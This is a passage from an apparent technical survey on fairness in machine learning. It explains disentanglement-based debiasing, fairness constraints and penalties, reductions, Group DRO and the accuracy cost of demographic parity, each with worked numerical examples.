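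The developer can choose which attributes to remove after the encoder has been trained. To stop a decision layer from using sex, the developer deletes the coordinate for sex, or fills it with random noise, and trains the decision layer on the rest. To protect women over 60 as a group, the developer deletes the coordinates for both sex and age. Adversarial training doesn't allow this later choice, because the developer has to set the adversary's target before training the encoder.

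Deleting the coordinate for sex removes that information only if the total correlation and prediction terms are both effective. Without the prediction term, the coordinate could always be zero. It would then be independent of everything else, so the total correlation would not rise even if $z_{\text{task}}$ held all the information about sex. The prediction term prevents this. If the coordinate determines sex exactly and $z_{\text{task}}$ is independent of the coordinate, then $z_{\text{task}}$ is also independent of sex. Any information about sex that the coordinate misses may stay in $z_{\text{task}}$ unpenalised.

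### Red sevens

The total correlation penalty demands independence in the training data, and biased training data is the reason for debiasing in the first place. Take a set of coloured digits with only ones and sevens, in equal numbers. Suppose that 95% of the sevens are red and 95% of the ones are green. Telling the digits apart takes 1 bit of information. If $z_{\text{task}}$ is independent of the colour $a$, then

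$$I(z_{\text{task}};y) \;\le\; I(z_{\text{task}};a) + I(z_{\text{task}};y\mid a) \;\le\; 0 + H(y\mid a) \approx 0.29\ \text{bits}$$

If the task part is independent of colour, its information about the digit cannot exceed this remaining uncertainty, so it loses at least 71% of the information about the digit.

A classifier on $z_{\text{task}}$ has to label the same share of red and green images "seven". If that share is half, it mislabels at least 45 of every 100 red images, because 95 of them are sevens. It also mislabels at least 45 of every 100 green images, because 95 of them are ones. Its accuracy on this data is therefore at most 55%, and no other share raises that limit.

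The loss is avoidable in principle. On images with random colours, a representation of the digit's shape would identify the digit perfectly and be independent of colour. In the biased data, the same representation predicts colour with 95% accuracy, so the penalty applies to it as it would to a colour detector.

Jang and Wang (2024) argue in *FADES* that two codes cannot be independent if one predicts the label well, the other predicts the attribute well, and the label and attribute are correlated. FFVAE does not use the task label to train its encoder, but its reconstruction loss creates a similar conflict because the decoder needs the shape to reconstruct a seven.

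Training can satisfy every term by moving the shape into $b$, because a coordinate is a real number and can encode the digit along with the colour. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *README*, found that FFVAE's protected coordinates for face images predicted attractiveness, the target attribute, better than the remaining coordinates did. Deleting the protected coordinates therefore removes much of the information the classifier needs.

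### A code for what label and attribute share

Park and colleagues added a third, shared part to the representation for information that helps predict both the target and the protected attribute. When making predictions, they discard the protected part and pass the shared part through an extra layer, trained against an adversary to remove information about the protected attribute. They then add the result to the task part.

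FADES defines the shared part more exactly. It has a code $z_Y$ for the label, $z_A$ for the attribute, $z_R$ for what they share, and optionally $z_X$ for everything else, such as the background. The network predicts the label from $z_Y$ and $z_R$, and the attribute from $z_A$ and $z_R$. FADES requires the two predictions to be independent *given* $z_R$, rather than independent outright.

To see why this is possible, suppose each image has a hidden setting, either "red seven" or "green one". The digit matches the setting in 97.4% of images, and so does the colour, with exceptions that occur independently. Digit and colour then match each other in 95% of images, as before. Among images with the same setting, however, the colour gives no information about the digit. Let $z_R$ store the setting, $z_Y$ whether the digit is an exception, and $z_A$ whether the colour is one. The three codes are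 independent, and $z_R$ and $z_Y$ together determine the digit exactly, as $z_R$ and $z_A$ do the colour.

With a shared code, $z_Y$ alone carries no information about the digit in this example, while $z_R$ predicts both digit and colour with 97.4% accuracy. Under any arrangement, $z_Y$ can carry at most 0.29 bits about the digit if it is independent of colour. Jang and Wang give later classifiers only $z_Y$, which is fair but may reduce accuracy. If these classifiers exceed the limit on such data, the codes are not fully independent.

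FADES measures the remaining dependence by conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when two variables are independent given a third:

$$I(\hat y; a\mid z_R) = H(\hat y\mid z_R) - H(\hat y\mid a, z_R)$$

Both entropies come from averages over a batch of $n$ images. For image $k$, the network combines its shared code with the label code of every image $i$ in the batch:

$$p(y\mid z_R^{(k)}) \approx \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p\big(y\mid z_R^{(k)}, z_Y^{(i)}\big)$$

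For the entropy that also conditions on $a$, the average covers only images with that attribute value. If $z_Y$ contains the colour, averaging over red images gives a different result from averaging over all images, and the loss rises. The rest of the loss is a matching term for the attribute prediction. The averages make sense only if $z_Y$ and $z_R$ are independent, so FADES also penalises the total correlation between its codes.

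The conditional information can fall to zero without separating digit from colour. This happens if $z_R$ holds everything about both, because no dependence then remains. To discourage this, FADES rewards uncertainty in predictions made from $z_R$ alone.

### CAD-VAE

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CAD-VAE*, keep this design and change how it separates the codes. They write $S$ for the attribute, and the four codes are:

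- $z_X$, information irrelevant to both label and attribute
- $z_Y$, information about the label
- $z_S$, information about the attribute
- $z_R$, information that label and attribute share

Jang and Wang used the true attribute in one half of the conditional information and the true label in the other. Ma and colleagues start instead from the dependence between the two predictions:

$$I(\hat Y;\hat S\mid z_R) = H(\hat Y\mid z_R) - H(\hat Y\mid \hat S, z_R)$$

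They derive a simpler loss from it in three moves. The prediction $\hat S$ is a function of $z_S$ and $z_R$, so they replace it with $z_S$, which turns the last entropy into $H(\hat Y\mid z_S,z_R)$. They treat $H(\hat Y\mid z_R)$ as a constant. Finally they drop $z_R$ from the condition. With the mirror-image term for the attribute, the encoder minimises

$$L_{\text{CMI}} = -\big(H(\hat Y\mid z_S) + H(\hat S\mid z_Y)\big)$$

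To compute it, they train two "opponent" classifiers, one predicting the label from $z_S$ and the other the attribute from $z_Y$. They then update the encoder's weights to make both opponents' predictions as uncertain as possible, using the entropy term that Roy and Boddeti used against an adversary.

The last step weakens the guarantee. Since extra conditions can only reduce uncertainty, $-H(\hat Y\mid z_S)$ is a lower bound on $-H(\hat Y\mid z_S,z_R)$, and lowering it need not lower the quantity it bounds. In the switch example, suppose that $z_S$ also stored whether the *digit* is an exception. This alone would reveal nothing about the digit, so the opponent would be maximally uncertain, but combined with $z_R$ it would reveal the digit completely. Only the total correlation penalty, which CAD-VAE also includes, discourages this, because $z_S$ and $z_Y$ would then hold the same fact.

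Another loss controls what goes into the shared code. The encoder maximises

$$I(\hat Y;Y\mid z_R) = H(\hat Y\mid z_R) - H(\hat Y\mid Y, z_R)$$

and the corresponding quantity for the attribute. Raising the first entropy keeps $z_R$ from settling the prediction by itself, which blocks the same cheat as in FADES. Lowering the second makes $z_R$ informative among images with the same true label. The calculation again mixes one image's shared code with other images' label codes.

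In an experiment on face images, with smiling as the label and gender as the attribute, Ma and colleagues replaced one face's $z_S$ and $z_R$ with those of another. The decoder then added makeup or a moustache, which illustrates the kind of features that end up in a shared code.

### Two encoders and swapped features

Some methods omit the decoder, since a classifier doesn't need reconstructed images. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trains two encoders together, one for the task features $z_{\text{task}}$ and one for the bias features $z_{\text{bias}}$. Each encoder has its own classifier, and both classifiers receive both sets of features. To keep the roles separate, neither classifier's loss updates the other's encoder.

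The method has no attribute labels to tell it which features are which. It assumes instead that the bias is easier to learn than the task, an idea it takes from *Learning from Failure*. The bias branch trains with a loss that emphasises examples it already classifies confidently, so it settles on colour. The task branch gives each image the weight

$$W = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{bias}}}{\mathrm{CE}_{\text{task}} + \mathrm{CE}_{\text{bias}}}$$

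where CE is each branch's cross-entropy on the true label. Suppose the task branch gives every seven a probability of 0.5. If the bias branch gives a green seven a probability of 0.05, the weight is 0.81. For a red seven to which it gives 0.95, the weight is 0.07. The task branch thus learns mostly from the bias-conflicting examples.

Bias-conflicting images are rare, however, and a network can memorise them. On coloured digits, Lee and colleagues got higher accuracy with a few bias-conflicting images per batch from a varied pool than with half of each batch drawn from a small pool. They therefore add variety by permuting the bias features across the images in each batch, which may combine the shape of a red seven with the colour of a green digit. The task classifier must still predict "seven", while the bias classifier must predict the label of the image that supplied the colour.

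Lee and colleagues use shuffled vectors as training examples, whereas FactorVAE uses a discriminator to make the real vectors resemble them. In the swapped data, colour no longer predicts the digit, so the task features can keep all the shape information and still satisfy any independence requirement. This avoids the 0.29-bit limit, provided that the two encoders have already separated shape from colour. Early in training the features are still mixed, and a swap gives them the wrong label. Lee and colleagues therefore wait 10,000 training steps before they start swapping.

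The finished classifier still receives the bias features. It learned to ignore them during training, but an attacker could read the colour from the representation.

### EnD: angles between examples

The regulariser in Tartaglione, Barbano and Grangetto (2021), in *EnD*, separates no coordinates at all. It adds a term to the ordinary classification loss that changes the angles between representations. First it scales each $z_i$ to length 1, so that the product $z_i\cdot z_j$ is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Barbano, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, write the term for example $i$ as

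$$R_i = \frac{\alpha}{|B_i|}\sum_{j\in B_i} z_i\cdot z_j \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|J_i|}\sum_{j\in J_i} z_i\cdot z_j$$

$B_i$ contains the other examples in the batch with the same bias attribute, and $J_i$ those with the same label but a different attribute. Minimising $R_i$ turns red images away from one another and draws red sevens towards green sevens. (The 2021 version uses the absolute value in the first sum, so it aims for right angles rather than opposite directions.)

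The two sums are not equally useful when the bias is strong. In the set of ones and sevens, about 90% of the pairs of red images consist of two sevens, so the first sum mostly pushes apart images of the same digit. The second sum has to correct this, but it depends on rare examples. A batch with 26 sevens, each red with probability 95%, contains no seven of another colour about a quarter of the time. Tartaglione and colleagues acknowledge that the second sum cannot always be applied, though it helped more than the first in their tests.

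Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*, explain why EnD does not guarantee independence. EnD encourages the representations within each bias group to spread evenly in all directions, but two groups can both do this and still have different distributions. Their method matches each group's whole distribution to a common target. An exact match guarantees independence, so the 0.29-bit limit would apply again in the red sevens example.

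Barbano and colleagues also adapt EnD to data without attribute labels. They first train a standard network, which learns colour if colour is easier to learn than shape. Then they cluster its representations and use each image's cluster in place of its colour label. They fit the clusters and choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on a validation set they assume is unbiased. If the bias is unknown, such a set may be as hard to obtain as the labels.

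### Attribute labels and hidden adversaries

No method here needs attribute labels once training is over. During training, their requirements differ:

| Method | Attribute labels | Task labels for the encoder | Adversarial networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFVAE | yes | no | discriminator |
| Park and colleagues' three-part VAE | yes | yes | discriminator, attribute and label classifiers |
| FADES | yes | yes | discriminator |
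| CAD-VAE | yes | yes | discriminator, attribute and label classifiers |
| Feature swapping | no | yes | none |
| EnD | yes | yes | none |
| EnD with clusters | no, but an unbiased validation set | yes | none |

Jang and Wang's objective includes a conditional information term that needs no adversarial training and a total correlation penalty that does, although they describe their approach as free of it. The penalty trains the encoder against a discriminator, which is trained to detect any dependence between codes without using the attribute labels. CAD-VAE's adversaries are more like those in the previous section, because one of them predicts the attribute from the task code.

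Disentanglement can therefore have the same training problems as adversarial removal. Creager and colleagues found that simple alternating updates were stable enough for small synthetic images, though less so when $\gamma$ was large and $\alpha$ was small. The discriminator did not scale to photographs of faces, so they replaced it with a direct but biased estimate of the total correlation.

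## Fairness constraints and penalties in the training objective

A developer can also write the permitted amount of bias directly into the training problem. Training then minimises the task loss subject to a limit on a fairness gap:

$$\min_{\theta}\ L_y(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Delta(\theta)\le\delta$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the network's weights, $\Delta$ for a measure such as the demographic parity gap, and $\delta$ for the tolerance. With $\delta = 0.05$, the groups' acceptance rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points.

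Ordinary training cannot solve this problem as it stands, because gradient descent minimizes a single quantity and has no built-in way to enforce a limit. It also cannot use acceptance rates directly, because they count decisions. If the threshold is 0.5, raising someone's score from 0.52 to 0.53 changes no decision, so the gradient of the rate is zero.

### Fixed weights and multipliers

The simplest way to discourage a gap is to add a penalty $R$ to the loss, with a weight $\lambda$ that stays fixed throughout training:

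$$\min_{\theta}\ L_y(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)$$

A developer who wants a gap below 5 points has to guess $\lambda$, train the network, measure the gap and try again. The result can be sensitive to the guess. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2026) predicted income in Virginia from Folktables data and wanted the average loss of each marital-status group to stay within 0.05 of the mean across groups. Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 cut the average violation from 0.030 to 0.001 but raised the task loss from 0.475 to 0.512. In another experiment, with a different penalty, doubling the weight from 2 to 4 raised the task loss from 0.42 to 0.68. A network that gives everyone a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, so the network with the heavier penalty had learned almost nothing.

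Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, prefer constraints to penalties because a constraint has an absolute meaning. A requirement that a classifier find 80% of the positive cases in India means the same thing whether the developer sets one such requirement or a hundred, but penalty weights can interact in unexpected ways.

The usual way to enforce a constraint is to let training adjust the weight, which then goes by the name of a *Lagrange multiplier*. After each step on the network's weights, the multiplier changes in proportion to the violation:

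$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\Delta - \delta)\big)$$

Suppose the gap is 0.18, the tolerance is 0.05 and the step size $\eta$ is 2. The multiplier rises by $2 \times 0.13 = 0.26$, so the next steps give the gap more weight. If the gap later falls to 0.03, the multiplier falls by 0.04 and the task loss regains some relative weight. Training can settle only where the gap equals the tolerance, or where the gap is smaller and the multiplier is zero.

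### Limiting the representation or the output

A penalty can apply to the representation $z$ or to the network's output. On the representation, a common choice is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which needs a measure of similarity between two vectors, called a kernel. The Gaussian kernel $\kappa(z,z') = \exp(-\|z-z'\|^2/2\sigma^2)$ is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. Write $S_{00}$ and $S_{11}$ for the average similarity within each group, and $S_{01}$ for the average similarity between members of different groups. Then

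$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = S_{00} + S_{11} - 2S_{01}$$

With this kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the representations have the same distribution in both groups. The penalty therefore serves the same purpose as an adversary on $z$ and reduces accuracy by a similar amount, but it doesn't require a second network.

A penalty on the output, like an adversary on the output, does not restrict other classifiers later built on $z$, but it lets the encoder keep information that the current decision layer learns to offset.

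### Equal averages, unequal decisions

The most direct output penalty is the *smoothed gap*. It replaces each decision with a smooth function $\phi$ of $d(x)$, the signed distance of input $x$ from the decision boundary:

$$\widetilde{\Delta}_{DP} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(d(x))\mid a=0] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(d(x))\mid a=1]\,\Big|$$

If $\phi$ is a sigmoid, this is the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. For equalized odds, the same calculation applies separately to each true label.

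A smoothed gap of zero does not ensure equal acceptance rates. Take two groups and a threshold of 0.5:

| | Scores | Average score | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | half 0.9, half 0.2 | 0.55 | 50% |
| Second group | all 0.55 | 0.55 | 100% |

The stand-in constraint is fully satisfied, but the real gap is 50 points. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, call the difference between the real gap and its smooth version the "surrogate-fairness gap". Training lowers the smooth version but does nothing to reduce this difference.

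The problem can be worse when $\phi$ has no upper limit. With $\phi(d) = d$, which is equivalent to penalising the covariance between the attribute and the distance, one applicant 50 units inside the boundary counts as much as fifty applicants one unit inside it. Yao and colleagues trace unfair results and unstable training to such distant points. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes another version, $\phi(d) = \min(0,d)$, which ignores how far accepted applicants are from the boundary but still weights rejected applicants by distance. A group with 10% of its members rejected at distance 0.9 therefore gets the same value as one with 90% rejected at distance 0.1.

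Yao and colleagues propose a bounded sigmoid-shaped function and prove a limit on the violation under it. The table shows why a steeper curve helps. Under a standard sigmoid, the scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.55 correspond to distances of about 2.2, −1.4 and 0.2 from the boundary. If these distances are multiplied by ten before the sigmoid is applied, the group averages become 0.50 and 0.88, so the smoothed gap rises from 0 to 38 points, much closer to the real 50. However, a very steep curve is nearly flat away from the boundary, so most examples again contribute almost no gradient.

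### Penalties that compare more than averages

The *prejudice remover* penalises the mutual information between the decision and the attribute, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*, write as

$$R_{PR} = \sum_{\hat y}\sum_{a} p(\hat y, a)\,\log\frac{p(\hat y,a)}{p(\hat y)\,p(a)}$$

For the actual decisions in the table, with groups of equal size, the mutual information is 0.31 bits. But if training estimates each group's acceptance rate by its average score, to obtain a gradient, the penalty is zero and misses the difference between the groups' decisions, as the smoothed gap does.

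The *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) looks at pairs of people. For a batch of $n$ people, the matrix $K$ contains the similarity $\kappa(s_i,s_j)$ between each pair of scores, and $L$ contains a 1 for each pair from the same group and a 0 for every other pair. The penalty is

$$R_{HSIC} = \frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac1n \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Multiplying by $H$ subtracts row and column averages, so the result is large when people with similar scores tend to belong to the same group. With a Gaussian kernel and unlimited data, it is zero only if score and attribute are independent.

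For two groups, HSIC reduces to the MMD of their scores. If one group makes up a share $p$ of the data,

$$R_{HSIC} = 2p^2(1-p)^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2$$

The factor is 0.125 for groups of equal size and 0.016 if one group makes up a tenth of the data. In the second case, the penalty for the same difference between groups is therefore about an eighth as large, unless the developer raises $\lambda$.

Liu and colleagues' *Cauchy-Schwarz regulariser* (December 2025) compares the score distributions $p$ and $q$ of the two groups by

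$$D_{CS}(p;q) = -\log\frac{\big(\int p(s)\,q(s)\,ds\big)^2}{\int p(s)^2ds\ \int q(s)^2ds}$$

This is zero exactly when the distributions are the same. In practice, training estimates it from the same three averages as the MMD:

$$\widetilde D_{CS} = \log S_{00} + \log S_{11} - 2\log S_{01}$$

If each distribution is represented as a vector, the MMD measures the distance between the two vectors, while the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence depends only on the angle between them. Liu and colleagues add the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence to the usual cross-entropy loss with a fixed weight.

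Both kernel penalties detect the problem in the table, although the average scores are equal. With $\sigma = 0.35$, the similarities are $S_{00} = 0.57$, $S_{11} = 1$ and $S_{01} = 0.61$, which gives a squared MMD of 0.35 and a Cauchy-Schwarz divergence of 0.43.

Liu and colleagues prove that the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence when both distributions are Gaussian, and present this as a tighter bound. But a smaller penalty does not necessarily give a better guarantee. Suppose half of each group has scores in a band 0.005 wide around 0.55. The other half has scores spread evenly from 0.6 to 1 in one group and from 0 to 0.4 in the other. The acceptance rates are 100% and 50%, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. Yet the exact Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is only 0.025, because squaring the densities gives the narrow shared band most of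 the weight. Kernel smoothing blurs the band and reduces the problem, so the protection depends on the choice of $\sigma$.

### The reductions approach

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, turn the constrained problem into a series of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes are weighted more heavily than others. This avoids smooth approximations in the constraint. For demographic parity, they require each group's acceptance rate to be within $\varepsilon$ of the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on debiasing methods, points out that two groups on opposite sides of the overall rate can therefore differ by up to $2\varepsilon$.

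Each group has one multiplier for accepting too many people and one for accepting too few. Let $\lambda_a$ be the first minus the second, and let $p_a$ be the group's share of the data. For a training example with label $y$ from group $a$, the costs of rejecting and accepting are

$$C^0 = \mathbf{1}[y\ne 0], \qquad C^1 = \mathbf{1}[y\ne 1] + \frac{\lambda_a}{p_a} - \sum_{a'}\lambda_{a'}$$

Suppose the groups are equally large and the classifier accepts too many people from group 0, so that $\lambda_0 = 0.1$ and $\lambda_1 = 0$. Accepting someone from group 0 now costs 0.1 more than before, and accepting someone from group 1 costs 0.1 less. Only the difference between the two costs matters, so this amounts to giving the examples new weights:

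| Training example | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0, positive | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Group 0, negative | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Group 1, positive | 1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| Group 1, negative | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If $\lambda_0$ rose above 1, rejecting a positive example from group 0 would give a lower loss than accepting it, so the algorithm would train on the opposite label.

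The full procedure repeats these steps:

1. Compute the costs from the current multipliers.
2. Train a classifier that minimises the total cost.
3. Measure how far this classifier violates each constraint. Add the violation, times a step size, to a running total $t_k$ for that constraint.
4. Set each multiplier to $\lambda_k = B\,e^{t_k}/(1+\sum_j e^{t_j})$, where $B$ caps their sum.
5. Average all the classifiers and all the multipliers so far. Stop if neither a better classifier nor different multipliers could improve on these averages by more than a chosen amount $\nu$.

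The output is a *randomised classifier*, which picks one of the trained classifiers at random for each decision. Randomisation makes the objective linear in the probabilities of picking each classifier, which ensures that an equilibrium between the classifier and the multipliers exists. It also means that the same applicant could get different decisions on different days.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that the procedure finds a nearly optimal classifier, but the guarantee is weak at practical settings. For demographic parity with two groups, the procedure takes at most $16B^2\ln 5/\nu^2$ rounds, each of which trains a new classifier. With $B = 10$ and $\nu = 0.05$, this limit is about a million rounds. Even then, the result may exceed the tolerance by $(1+2\nu)/B$, or 11 percentage points, not counting sampling error. The procedure can stop much earlier, and it worked well in experiments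 with logistic regression and decision trees. But the proof assumes that step 2 finds the best possible classifier every time, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

The randomised classifier also requires storing all the intermediate models, which *FIFA* (2022) notes is less feasible for large networks. The alternative is a grid search, which trains one classifier for each of many fixed values of the multipliers and keeps the best. With two groups, demographic parity requires a search in one dimension and equalized odds in two. With four groups, they require three and six dimensions, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

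### Real constraints with smooth gradients

Cotter and colleagues use the smoothed constraint only where training needs a gradient. Their *proxy-Lagrangian* method updates the network's weights using the gradient of the smoothed constraint, but it updates the multipliers, which set how strongly each constraint is enforced, using the original constraint, computed by counting the classifier's actual decisions. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) explains that if both updates used the smoothed constraint, training would satisfy that constraint and not the original one.

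In the earlier example, the second group's acceptance rate is 50 points too high, so its multiplier rises even though the average scores are equal. Training then lowers that group's scores. But if the scores all stay identical, the acceptance rate drops from 100% to zero when they fall below 0.5, and the opposite constraint is violated. The multipliers then push the scores back up, and training oscillates.

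A random choice between two networks solves this. If one gives the second group a score of 0.55 and the other 0.45, choosing each half the time accepts 50% of the group. Cotter and colleagues show that for neural networks a stable solution may not exist as a single model but does exist as a mixture, and they show how to reduce that mixture to at most $m+1$ models for $m$ constraints. Two constraints, one in each direction, would therefore need at most three networks. As with the reductions approach, the guarantee assumes a perfect optimiser, but in practice they use stochastic gradient descent.

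A network may meet a constraint on its training data but violate it on new data. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) therefore measures the violation on separate validation data when updating the multipliers.

### Stochastic algorithms for deep networks

Kliachkin and colleagues train a single network on small random batches. They limit the difference between the groups' average losses, $|\ell_0(\theta) - \ell_1(\theta)| \le \delta$, because, unlike an acceptance rate, a loss changes continuously. This limit is equivalent to two constraints of the form $c(\theta)\le 0$, one for each sign of the difference. They implement three recent algorithms that handle such constraints in different ways.

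**The smoothed augmented Lagrangian method** uses multipliers and two additional terms:

$$L_y(\theta) + \lambda^\top c(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|c(\theta)\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2$$

The squared constraint strengthens the pressure when the violation is large. The last term keeps the weights close to $\bar\theta$, a running average of their earlier values, to damp oscillation. (An auxiliary variable for each constraint absorbs any slack, so that the squared term need not penalise a constraint that holds with room to spare.) Each round has three steps:

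1. Measure the constraints on a random sample and add $\eta c$ to the multipliers. If they have grown beyond a set limit, reset them to zero.
2. Take a gradient step on $\theta$. The squared term's gradient is a product of the constraint's value and its slope, so the algorithm estimates these from separate samples. With the same sample, their errors would be correlated and would bias the product.
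3. Move $\bar\theta$ part of the way towards $\theta$.

**The switching subgradient method** has no multipliers. It measures the constraint's value on a batch and compares it with a small allowance that shrinks over time. If the value is within the allowance, the next step lowers the task loss. Otherwise, the step lowers only the constraint's value. The method returns one of the later versions of the network, chosen at random.

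**The stochastic ghost method** solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find a direction that lowers the task loss while keeping a linear approximation of the constraints within a relaxed limit. Solving this problem on one batch would give a biased direction, so the method combines the solutions from four batches, whose sizes are partly random.

Kliachkin and colleagues note that no existing algorithm has a convergence guarantee for this setting, where both the loss and the constraints are random, non-convex and non-smooth. The proof for the augmented Lagrangian method, for example, covers only linear constraints.

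Their experiment on race and income in Oklahoma shows another way a stand-in can fail. The switching method satisfied the constraint on losses best, but its decisions were slightly more unequal than those from standard training. On test data, its measure of unequal acceptance, which is half the demographic parity gap for two groups, was 0.103, compared with 0.098 for standard training. The error rates were similar, at 21.2% and 20.9% respectively.

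The plots from Kliachkin and colleagues show predictions clustered near the middle of the scale, which explains this better than their own account, that the method favours the task loss over the constraint. Their tuning results suggest the opposite, since the chosen settings gave a task loss of 0.567, compared with 0.406 for standard training, and a very small constraint violation. When scores are close to 0.5, correct and wrong predictions have similar losses. A correct prediction with probability 0.51 has a loss of 0.67, and a wrong one with probability 0.49 for the true label has a loss of 0.71. If all scores are this close to 0.5, a group with only correct decisions and a group with only wrong ones differ in loss by just 0.04. The network can therefore equalise the losses by becoming less confident, without changing its decisions.

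### Group DRO

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, has no tolerance for a gap. It minimises the average loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \ell_g(\theta)$$

The groups are usually combinations of label and attribute, such as blond men. Cotter and colleagues point out that minimising the largest group loss is also a constrained problem, in which we minimise a number $\xi$ subject to $\ell_g(\theta)\le\xi$ for every group $g$.

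Group DRO minimizes the worst group's loss, so it never rewards harming the group that does better, whereas a limit on the gap between groups can. Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 0.6. Raising the first to 0.55 would satisfy a gap limit of 0.05 but leave the worst loss at 0.6. However, Group DRO may leave a large gap if it cannot improve the worst group any further.

Training gives each group a weight $q_g$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and alternates between two updates:

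$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}e^{\eta \ell_{g'}}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla \ell_g(\theta)$$

For example, four groups start with weights of 25% and have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.5. With $\eta = 1$, the last group's weight rises to 52% after one update. In practice, the algorithm estimates the losses from random batches and uses much smaller steps. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which put all the weight on the worst group at each step, was unstable in some settings.

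Group DRO fails if the network can memorise its training data, because every group's training loss then approaches zero and there is no worst group left to improve. On the hair colour task, it had the same worst-group accuracy with default settings as standard training, 41.1%. With a much stronger penalty on large network weights, which prevents a perfect fit, Group DRO reached 86.7%. The same penalty did not help standard training, which reached 37.8%.

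Small groups are easier to memorise, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ examples. With $C = 1$, this adds 0.1 for a group of 100 and 0.01 for a group of 10,000, which shifts training towards the small group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on hair colour by another 1.1 points.

### When attribute labels are needed

All the methods in this section need attribute labels during training to compute a gap, a group's loss or the dependence between score and attribute. Demographic parity does not need the task labels $y$, so a developer can enforce it on additional data that has only attribute labels. Equalized odds needs task and attribute labels for the same people, as does Group DRO when its groups combine the two.

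A network needs the attribute at the time of a decision only if it takes the attribute as an input. The networks in Han and colleagues' benchmark do not, but Liu and colleagues define theirs as a function of both the attribute and the other features, so a model of that form requires each person's group. The separate thresholds that Hardt and colleagues set after training also require it.

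## Proofs of what equal acceptance rates cost in accuracy

A perfect classifier accepts each group at its base rate. If the base rates differ, equal acceptance rates force some errors, and Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved how many. Write $b_a$ for the base rate of group $a$, $q_a$ for the share of the group that the classifier accepts, and $e_a$ for its error rate in that group. If $q_0 = q_1$, then

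$$e_0 + e_1 \ \ge\ |b_0 - b_1|$$

The proof has three steps:

1. In each group, false positives push the number of accepted people above the number of qualified people, and false negatives push it below. The difference between $q_a$ and $b_a$ therefore cannot exceed the two kinds of error added together: $|q_a - b_a| \le e_a$.
2. By the triangle inequality, $|b_0 - b_1| \le |b_0 - q_0| + |q_0 - q_1| + |q_1 - b_1|$.
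3. Equal acceptance rates make the middle term zero. By step 1, the outer terms are at most $e_0$ and $e_1$.

In the earlier example of two groups of 100 applicants, 50 people are qualified in the first group and 30 in the second. Under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.20, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.10 or more. A classifier can achieve the minimum sum, with an error rate of 0.10 in each group, by accepting 40 people from each. It accepts 40 of the 50 qualified people in the first group, and all 30 qualified people plus 10 unqualified people in the second. The careless classifier from the first section also accepted 40 people from each group, but its error rates were 0.10 in the first and, on average, 0.46 in the second.

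The theorem counts both groups equally, whatever their size, but overall error does not. Suppose the second group makes up 10% of the population. A classifier that accepts 50% of each group can be perfect for the majority and have an error rate of 0.20 for the minority. Its overall error is then

$$0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.20 = 0.02$$

No classifier with equal acceptance rates can have a lower overall error here. Accepting 30% of each group instead would put the errors in the majority and raise the overall error to 0.18. The usual task loss averages over examples, so under a parity constraint it is lower when the errors fall on the minority. Despite its 98% overall accuracy, the classifier wrongly accepts 20 of every 70 unqualified people in the minority, which gives a worst-group accuracy of 71%. If the minority had the higher base rate, the classifier would wrongly reject qualified people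 in the minority instead.

### Approximate parity and the three families

Trained classifiers rarely reach exact parity. Keeping the middle term in step 2 gives a version for any gap:

$$e_0 + e_1 \ \ge\ |b_0 - b_1| - \Delta_{DP}$$

A tolerance of 5 points thus lowers the minimum in the example from 0.20 to 0.15. For representations, Zhao and Gordon replace the gap with the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of $z$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. This distance is twice the leakage to the best possible attacker, with guessing at 50%, so

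$$e_0 + e_1 \ \ge\ |b_0 - b_1| - 2 \times \text{leakage}$$

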